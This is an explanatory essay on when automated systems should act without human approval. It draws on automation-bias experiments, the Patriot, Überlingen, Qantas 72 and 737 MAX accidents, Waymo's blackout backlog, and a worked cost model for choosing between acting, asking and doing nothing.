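Every device in the MADIT-RIT trial acted without a person's approval, and the better ones required stronger evidence before delivering a shock, so the trial does not show that a person should approve each one. Instead of requiring prior approval, a designer who worries about false alarms can make the system wait a little longer or act only in clearer cases. The F-16's ground collision system already does this by waiting until a pull-up is almost too late.

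### Does approval catch errors?

Waiting for approval is worth the delay only if people reject bad proposals. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots do in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. The automation proposed changes to the flight, which took effect only if the pilots consented. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry out a sensible instruction incorrectly.

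The pilots often consented without noticing the conflict, especially when they were short of time. They were worst at spotting errors in how the automation would carry out an instruction, particularly when it was going to do more than they expected. This is a serious weakness, because requiring consent is meant to guard against unexpected actions. The experimenters put a conflict in every flight, so the results don't show how often airline pilots approve a mistake in normal service, where conflicts are much rarer.

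Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simplified flying task with a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time. Students are not trained pilots, but the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study did not do well either.

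Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. When automation took over more of a task, people usually performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but performed worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Software that chooses an action and then requests approval already does this, so requiring approval does not avoid the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. Laboratory tasks may therefore exaggerate the losses among experienced people doing complex work.

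Those experiments used simple automation or simulated advice, and they predate current AI. Research on medical AI has found similar effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside a suggested category they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped but was far from a reliable safeguard, since the figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

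*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. The researchers randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered checking its advice. One group could consult correct advice from GPT-4o on every case. For the other group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. The average diagnostic score was 85% in the group given only correct advice and 73% in the group given some wrong advice.

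This result is still relevant even though stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing the doctors. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but there is reason to expect that people would catch a smaller share of them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for targets such as tools among other objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who approves the proposals of a very reliable system is also looking for something rare.

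### The Patriot engagements of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at them. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification equipment did not reply, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British board of inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide, though accounts of the Patriot incidents often describe crews with only seconds to act.

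A person did decide in this case, but it made no difference. The crew relied on the same radar track and missing reply as the software. They had poor communications with their headquarters, which might have known about the returning aircraft, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms. The board also concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew had a minute to decide, and waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

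On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system was tracking a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew received an order to make their launchers ready, which they understood as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had only seconds to intervene and had not realised that they needed to.

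The US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying an aircraft could produce an unacceptable number of mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests that this would help only if operators also had better information.

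### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

A power cut on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's account a few days later, its robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as all-way stops, and they passed through more than 7,000 that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it had interpreted the situation correctly. While it waited for an answer, it was in practice operating under prior approval.

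Waymo's cars normally send requests for help at different times, but the power cut caused many to send them at once, and a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and 15 arrive. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes even if its question takes seconds to answer. Hiring enough staff for an ordinary day does not help much, because on the worst day far more requests arrive and everyone has the same problem.

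Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. It responded to the backlog by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This change probably makes sense, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions without help. But Waymo has an interest in saying so, and we can't tell from the number of successful crossings how often the confirmation requests prevented a mistake.

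### When approval does work

Prior approval has failed mostly where people were hurried, relied on information from the system itself, or had too many requests to answer. Defenders of approval can reasonably reply that these problems come from how an organisation sets it up, and some evidence suggests that fixing them helps.

Time is the simplest of these factors. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study noticed more conflicts when they were under less time pressure. The physicians who reviewed prescription renewals in Utah had no time limit, and they questioned some of the software's recommendations, though we don't know how many of those renewals would have harmed someone.

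People also need information that doesn't come from the system, and they have to use it. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had accurate gauges but often ignored them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think for themselves, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's advice. Among 199 participants, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than just showing an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its approval screen based on users' preferences may choose a poor one.

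Forming an independent opinion also takes skill, which people can lose. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might also explain the drop. If the AI caused it, approval could become less effective the longer people work with a good system.

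Reducing the number of requests works best when the remaining ones are those most likely to need a person. The Swedish MASAI trial did something close to this with nearly 106,000 women who had breast scans. Normally two radiologists read every scan. For half of the women, AI estimated the risk of cancer, and the scans with the highest risk went to two radiologists and the rest to one, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists saw the AI's marks and the whole image, and they made every decision about calling a woman back.

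The final results appeared in January 2026. Cancers that emerged between screenings, some of which the radiologists had missed, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no worse, and the difference is too small to prove that it was better. But the radiologists did not become noticeably worse at catching cancer, even though they had AI advice and read far fewer scans. They had days for each decision and could look at the evidence themselves. The only thing the software could decide without approval was how many radiologists would read each scan.

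## What has gone wrong when authority was badly divided?

One way to divide authority badly is to require an approval that nobody has the time or information to give. Airline accidents have exposed others. Over Überlingen, a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave the same crew opposite orders. On Qantas Flight 72, computers acted on false data and briefly did not respond to the captain's inputs. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections, and the first crew to die had never been told that the software existed.

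### Überlingen: two orders for one crew

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

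| Seconds before the collision | What happened | Whose decision the aircraft followed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic | Both still follow the controller's clearances |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly | The controller's |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend | Each crew has to choose |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot disconnects the autopilot and descends | Boeing: TCAS's |
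| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | Tupolev: the controller's |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster | Boeing: TCAS's |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear | No change |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster | Tupolev: still the controller's |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people | |

Either order alone would have kept the aircraft apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, and if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

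The Zurich controller had authority over both aircraft's altitudes but had lost much of the ability to use it. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts, and the controller was also guiding a delayed arrival from a second workstation. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller also could not know what TCAS had ordered unless a pilot reported it.

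In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, which seemed to settle the disagreement. He also said the other aircraft was to the right when it was to the left.

### Why the rules did not settle it

The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid. They left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict, and didn't cover contradictory instructions from TCAS and a controller. ICAO's training guidance told pilots to follow TCAS in that case, but this guidance was in an attachment to a 1997 letter.

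The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS orders that contradicted a clearance. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision, but also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order.

No course of action fully satisfied the Tupolev's manual. Descending broke its ban on manoeuvring against TCAS, while climbing or staying level meant disobeying the controller. FlightGlobal reports that both crews followed their own countries' standard procedures, but the Tupolev crew could not have done so fully. They had seconds to recognise the conflict, and the BFU found that they had never practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

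ICAO had some warning of the problem. In January 2001, two wide-body airliners nearly collided over Japan after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The Japanese investigators' report was dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### How ICAO rewrote them

In August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* urged governments to make sure that pilots give TCAS priority. Its training material explains that ignoring an order is so dangerous because the two aircraft's TCAS units have already agreed on directions. This leaves the other aircraft's unit with fewer choices, so it protects its crew less well than if the aircraft ignoring the order had no TCAS.

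*Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how ICAO then changed its procedures. Under the new text in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow a TCAS order immediately, "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order, and they must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.

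The new text still leaves pilots "full authority" to choose the best course of action. This makes the rule less clear, but some exception is necessary because TCAS cannot detect a failing engine or a nearby mountain. The BFU argued that a pilot who disagrees with a TCAS instruction usually has no better information about the traffic, especially at night. The new rule is clearer than the old one, but the European radar study found that pilots still often respond to TCAS late or too weakly.

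Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost level with each other, so neither unit reversed its orders. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed them, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied. Europe later required a version with improved reversals.

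### Qantas Flight 72: computers that ignored the captain

Pilots fly an Airbus A330 through computers. Moving the sidestick sends a request, which the computers turn into movements of the tail. The computers also monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers lower the nose before that happens.

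On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three units that measured its speed, angle of attack and other quantities. In *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) sets out what happened:

1. At 12:40:26 local time, one unit began sending occasional false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took over.
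2. For two minutes, the crew received false warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast. None of the messages suggested a problem with the flight controls.
3. At 12:42:27, the computers acted on a false angle of attack and pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.
4. The captain regained control and climbed back to 37,000 feet. The aircraft had lost 690 feet.
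5. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the computers did it again, less violently. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

The captain, Kevin Sullivan, had authority over the aircraft's pitch before and after each dive, but not during the two most critical seconds. AIN (2017) reports that he pulled the sidestick almost to its stop and the aircraft did not respond. The first dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

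### How one bad unit got past two good ones

The computers had three readings of the angle of attack, so a single faulty unit should not have mattered. They normally averaged the first two. If either of those differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value instead of the new ones for 1.2 seconds.

That worked well for a single spike. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers went back to the current readings, and if a second spike arrived at that moment, they treated it as valid data. Reviews, simulations and tests had not revealed the flaw when Airbus designed the system in the early 1990s.

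The ATSB found only this one case in more than 28 million flight hours, and judged that the same flaw was very unlikely to cause a worse outcome. The design therefore met the certification standard for a failure of this severity. The authority itself is hard to call unreasonable on this record, since the same protection may have prevented stalls on other flights. The mistake was letting the computers make a violent manoeuvre based on a reading that two of the three units contradicted.

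Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed this kind of fault, and European and Australian regulators made the procedure compulsory (ATSB, 2011). Airbus then redesigned the calculation to remove the 1.2-second memory and to reject a source for the rest of the flight if its angle readings become inconsistent. The second change is particularly useful because the faulty unit had been malfunctioning for two minutes before the first dive.

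### The 737 MAX: software that kept trying

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, which made the control column feel too light. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval whenever they were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was too high.

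Early in the design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if the aircraft was pulling high g-forces. Boeing later found that it needed MCAS at low speeds too, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original, and dropped the g-force condition. A single false reading could then trigger MCAS, because it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight.

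MCAS could move the tail 2.5 degrees each time it activated. If a pilot used the thumb switch on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and could then activate again. If the pilot undid only half of each movement, four activations would leave the tail 5 degrees further toward nose-down, about as far as it could go.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the regulator's agreement. The company reasoned that an MCAS fault would look like any other runaway tail motor, for which pilots already had a procedure. Some of the regulator's own engineers did not know that the limit on how far MCAS could tilt the horizontal tail had risen to 2.5 degrees.

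AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises the criticisms in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not test the full 2.5 degrees of tail movement in a simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. It also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. At MCAS's rate of about 0.27 degrees per second, the tail would have moved only 0.8 degrees in that time, but the Lion Air pilots took longer to respond.

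### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta, using a hand-turned wheel to move the tail. They did not know that MCAS was the cause, and nobody repaired the sensor.

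A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the thumb switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. According to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

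Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and reminded crews of the procedure for a runaway motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew switched off the motor, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Shortly before the crash, the electric motor was on again and MCAS moved the tail once more. The aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

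In both crashes the software, MCAS, could push the nose down without approval, and the pilots could in principle override it. But pulling back on the column, the most natural override, did not work. On older 737s, pulling back stopped the motor from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard because it was meant to operate while a pilot was pulling.

Regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. Indonesia's investigators told victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor, as Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. Boeing set out three limits on the redesigned software:

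1. MCAS compares both sensors and acts only if they agree.
2. It activates only once per event.
3. It can never move the tail so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling on the column.

The first limit would have kept MCAS from acting in either crash, because the second sensor was working in both. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, so MCAS stays off when they disagree. That is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The other two limits protect against faults that the comparison misses, such as both sensors failing in the same way. The US regulator also required pilots to train for these failures in a simulator before the aircraft carried passengers again in the United States.

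### Hard limits and soft limits

Qantas Flight 72 and the 737 MAX are often cited in an older argument between Airbus and Boeing. On Airbus airliners since the A320, computers normally keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. Pilots cannot exceed the computers' limits however far they move the sidestick. These limits stop the A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising its nose far enough to stall the wing.

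Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears the edge of its flight envelope, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go further. MCAS was an adjustment to how an older design handled, neither a hard nor a soft limit, although James Albright, a pilot who had long preferred Boeing aircraft, wrote after the crashes that the company had been caught "giving some supremacy to the computers".

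The best argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot maneuver as hard as the aircraft safely can. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once. Without the limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how close the aircraft is to a stall, and may pull too gently and hit the hill or too hard and lose control.

In January 2009, an A320 hit geese over New York and lost thrust in both engines. Its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. He held the stick fully back in the last seconds, while the computers kept the wing from stalling. The case only partly supports hard limits on what a pilot can command. Sullenberger has said that the software also kept the nose lower than it could safely have been, which made the impact harder. A skilled pilot might have landed safely without the limits.

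Defenders of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. An airliner's wings must withstand 1.5 times the greatest force expected in service, so a structure designed for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g, perhaps with damage. The formula for the F-16's pull-up shows that an airliner in a 30-degree dive at 300 knots loses about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 380 feet at 3.75 g. A pilot 500 feet above the ground would therefore need the harder pull and would accept damage to the wings. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because few pilots could pull that hard without overshooting.

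The case for soft limits is stronger when the computers receive false data. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in the same position. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the one that was right. They then lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew had to hold the stick well back to stop the descent, until they switched off one of the air data units, which removed the limit. Nobody was hurt. With a soft limit, the crew could have overridden the computers at once.

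Accident rates do not settle the question, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. But pilots losing control of a working aircraft has been one of the main causes of airline deaths, while false data have rarely made an Airbus dive. Hard limits therefore seem the better choice for airliners with three or more good sensors, provided the crew can remove them more quickly than by switching off air data units during a dive.

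### Would a human override have prevented these accidents?

It is tempting to conclude from these accidents that a person should always be able to overrule the machine. The table compares that conclusion with what happened:

| | Could the crew override the system? | Would a better override have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Yes, by ignoring TCAS | No |
| Qantas Flight 72 | Not during the first two seconds of a dive | Only a little, once the dive had begun |
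| Lion Air Flight 610 | Yes, but the crew did not know about MCAS | Probably |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 | Yes, but they then had to turn the wheel by hand | Probably |

In the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) gave correct instructions, but the Tupolev's crew was free to ignore them and followed the air traffic controller instead. If TCAS had controlled both aircraft through an autopilot link, as it does on some Airbus aircraft today, they would probably have missed each other. Even then, the Tupolev's crew could have disconnected the autopilot to obey the controller, so crews would still have needed a rule about whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

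On Qantas Flight 72, the captain wanted to override the computers and could not. An instant override would have reduced the 690-foot loss of height more than it reduced the injuries, because the computers' command lasted less than two seconds. Even a pilot who reacts quickly needs much of that time to notice the movement and pull back, and by then people without seat belts were already leaving their seats. The crew had a better opportunity in the two minutes between the first false data and the dive. They could have switched off the faulty unit then if anyone had told them to, and Airbus introduced that procedure the following week.

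The conclusion fits the 737 MAX best, though the aircraft already had override switches. The Lion Air crew on 28 October used them and survived. The next crew had the same switches but no off-duty pilot to help, and faced several alarms at once. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but then could not turn the trim wheel. An override that required only pulling on the column would have been much better, because both crews that crashed were already doing that. Boeing's third limit provides this, but comparing the two sensors would have saved both aircraft without any action by the pilots.

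## How can one calculate when a system should act without asking?

Whether a system should act, ask or do nothing depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm each mistake would do, and how quickly and accurately a person would answer. A small cost model can combine these, using seven quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the danger is real
- *M*: the cost of failing to act on a real danger
- *F*: the cost of acting on a false one
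- *q*: the chance that the person's answer comes too late to help
- *e*: the chance that a person who answers in time wrongly refuses
- *a*: the chance that a person wrongly approves an unnecessary action
- *k*: the cost of asking, such as the interruption

The costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all of them. A system that acts at once goes wrong only if the danger is false, and one that does nothing goes wrong only if it is real:

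cost of acting = (1 − p)F

cost of doing nothing = pM

Asking can go wrong either way. A real danger does harm if the answer comes too late, or if it comes in time but the person refuses. A false one does harm if the person approves the action anyway:

cost of asking = p[q + (1 − q)e]M + (1 − p)aF + k

These are averages over many similar alarms, and they assume that prompt action always prevents the harm.

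If asking isn't an option, acting is better than doing nothing when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Rearranging this gives F < p(F + M), so the two cost the same at

p = F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should act when the danger is at least 1% likely. This is why reactor designers accept far more unnecessary shutdowns than missed emergencies.

### A cheap action and a drastic one

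In 1995, a Boeing 757 strayed into the mountains near Cali, Colombia. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots pulled up and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes (panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down or descend) were still extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that the aircraft should have been able to retract the speed brakes by itself, since hardly any pilot would want them extended at full thrust.

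Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.9, M = 1,000, F = 10, q = 0.05, e = 0.1, a = 0.3 and k = 0.1. Then:

- acting costs 0.1 × 10 = 1
- asking costs 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.1, or about 131
- doing nothing costs 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

Retracting the speed brakes without asking is clearly best. Even if the pilot always answered in time, asking would result in an expected loss of about 90, because the pilot would sometimes refuse by mistake.

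Now suppose a system detects signs of damage in an engine and can shut the engine down in flight. Losing a healthy engine is serious, while running a damaged one a little longer may do less harm. Let M = 100, F = 1,000 and q = 0.01, with the other values unchanged. The expected harm is 100 from acting now, about 40 from asking and 90 from doing nothing. Asking is best because the pilot stops 70% of the unnecessary shutdowns.

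If the pilot has less time, q goes up. In the engine example, the expected loss from asking is 39.1 + 81q, which exceeds the expected loss of 90 from doing nothing when q is above about 0.63. Doing nothing is then the best choice, because the expected loss from acting is still 100. A lack of time therefore justifies acting without approval only if acting is also better than doing nothing.

The figure of 0.63 assumes that a late approval can't help against a real danger but can still set off an unnecessary shutdown. A designer can prevent such shutdowns by making each request expire. If answers are equally likely to be late for real and false dangers, the expected loss from asking becomes 39.1 + 51q, and asking remains better than doing nothing unless nearly every answer is late.

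### How sure does the system need to be?

The simplest precursor of this model comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a program that classifies things, such as printed letters, should decline to classify one. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and t for declining, the program should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. The model above gives the same rule if M and F are both 1 and the person answers instantly and is never wrong, because the only penalty for asking is then k.

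Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the program declines at each setting. For example, suppose lowering t from 6% to 5% makes it decline another 100 cases. Its answer in each of those cases had a 5 to 6% chance of being wrong, so the change avoids about five or six errors. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, but the program's probabilities have to be accurate.

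In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) added the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the chance was below a lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the lower and upper thresholds, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above the upper one.

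We can calculate both thresholds from the cost model. Let m = q + (1 − q)e, the chance that asking fails to deal with a real danger. Then asking becomes better than doing nothing at

p = (aF + k) ÷ [aF + (1 − m)M]

and acting becomes better than asking at

p = [(1 − a)F − k] ÷ [(1 − a)F + mM]

| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracting speed brakes | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 4.5% | Above 4.5% |
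| Shutting down an engine | Below 77% | 77% to 98% | Above 98% |

Sometimes there is no range in which asking is best. If asking is almost no burden, such a range exists only when a + m is less than 1, meaning that the person is more likely to approve a necessary action in time than to approve an unnecessary one. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice about 65% of the time. If people approved unnecessary actions that often, asking them would be worthwhile only if they also approved more than 65% of the necessary ones in time.

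The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act with less certainty.

### What should happen if nobody answers?

If the user didn't answer, LookOut apologised and disappeared. This is sensible for a calendar but would be disastrous for an aircraft with an unconscious pilot. With a veto, the system acts unless the user objects. In the speed brake example, the loss is about 86 with a veto and 131 with prior approval, if waiting for the veto does no harm. Allowing a veto is still much worse than acting at once, because the pilot sometimes stops a necessary action.

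If nobody answers, the system should choose the option with the lower expected loss, which means acting if p is above F ÷ (F + M) and doing nothing otherwise. By this rule, it should act in the speed-brake case and leave the engine running in the engine case.

If an emergency leaves no time for a veto, the system can at least announce its action while carrying it out. Inagaki calls this level 6.5, between levels 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The person has no say beforehand, but the announcement makes the action less surprising.

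A smaller action is often better than any of these. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. Similarly, a system could reduce power in an engine that is probably damaged instead of shutting it down. Suppose this prevented 80% of the harm if the engine was damaged and caused a loss of only 100 if it was healthy. The expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, which is less than the 40 for asking.

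### Who should decide whether to abort a take-off?

Inagaki used the same kind of reasoning to study engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew work out a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails above V1, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

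The rule is simple but hard to apply, because near V1 the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop. At 150 knots, the aircraft covers about 250 feet every second. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a study in which almost half of high-speed rejected take-offs were the wrong decision. That figure excludes pilots who wrongly continued, so we can't infer from it whether pilots are too ready to stop overall.

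Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a probability model with these assumptions:

1. A sensor alerts the pilot to an engine failure, but the alert may be false.
2. The pilot may misunderstand the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.
3. The pilot may hesitate, unable to say whether the alert is right.
4. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the situation.

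Inagaki then compared the expected loss, given that an alert had sounded, when the pilot decides and when the computer does. Neither was best at every speed:

- *Far below V1*, the pilot should have authority.
- *Almost at V1*, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate.
- *In between*, the answer depends on the situation.

The chance of a late answer rises steeply as the aircraft approaches V1. A late answer is also worse here than the cost model assumes, because a pilot who starts braking too late may run off the end of the runway, when either braking promptly or continuing the takeoff would have been safer.

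One alternative is to leave the pilot in charge and improve the display. An "Engine failure" alert means stop before the decision speed, V1, and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret the alert under pressure. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999), a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional warning. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

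The proof depends on the model's assumptions, so an airline would still need to know how often its sensors and pilots are wrong. Engine failure is also only one reason to abort. A computer that monitors only the engines might continue a take-off with jammed flight controls, which could be fatal. The result is therefore a good argument for letting a computer decide how to respond to one well-measured failure in the last seconds before V1, but a weaker argument for letting it make every decision about whether to abort.

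### Acting later, with better evidence

So far, p has been fixed, but a system often becomes surer as it collects more data. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a car that warns the driver with one that brakes. A warning prevents a crash only if three things happen:

chance of prevention = (car recognises the danger) × (car notices that the driver isn't braking) × (driver responds in time)

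Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the three chances were 95%, 98% and 70%, a warning would prevent 65% of the crashes and automatic braking 93%. Both systems would respond to false dangers equally often, but unnecessary braking does more harm than an unnecessary warning.

Either car could reduce false alarms by waiting until the last moment to judge the danger, but this works less well for a warning because the driver needs time to react. A system that acts alone can therefore wait longer for good evidence. In the engine example, suppose ten more seconds of data would rule out nine in ten false alarms and the delay did no harm. The expected loss from acting would then fall from 100 to 10 per original alarm, compared with about 13 for asking after the same delay.

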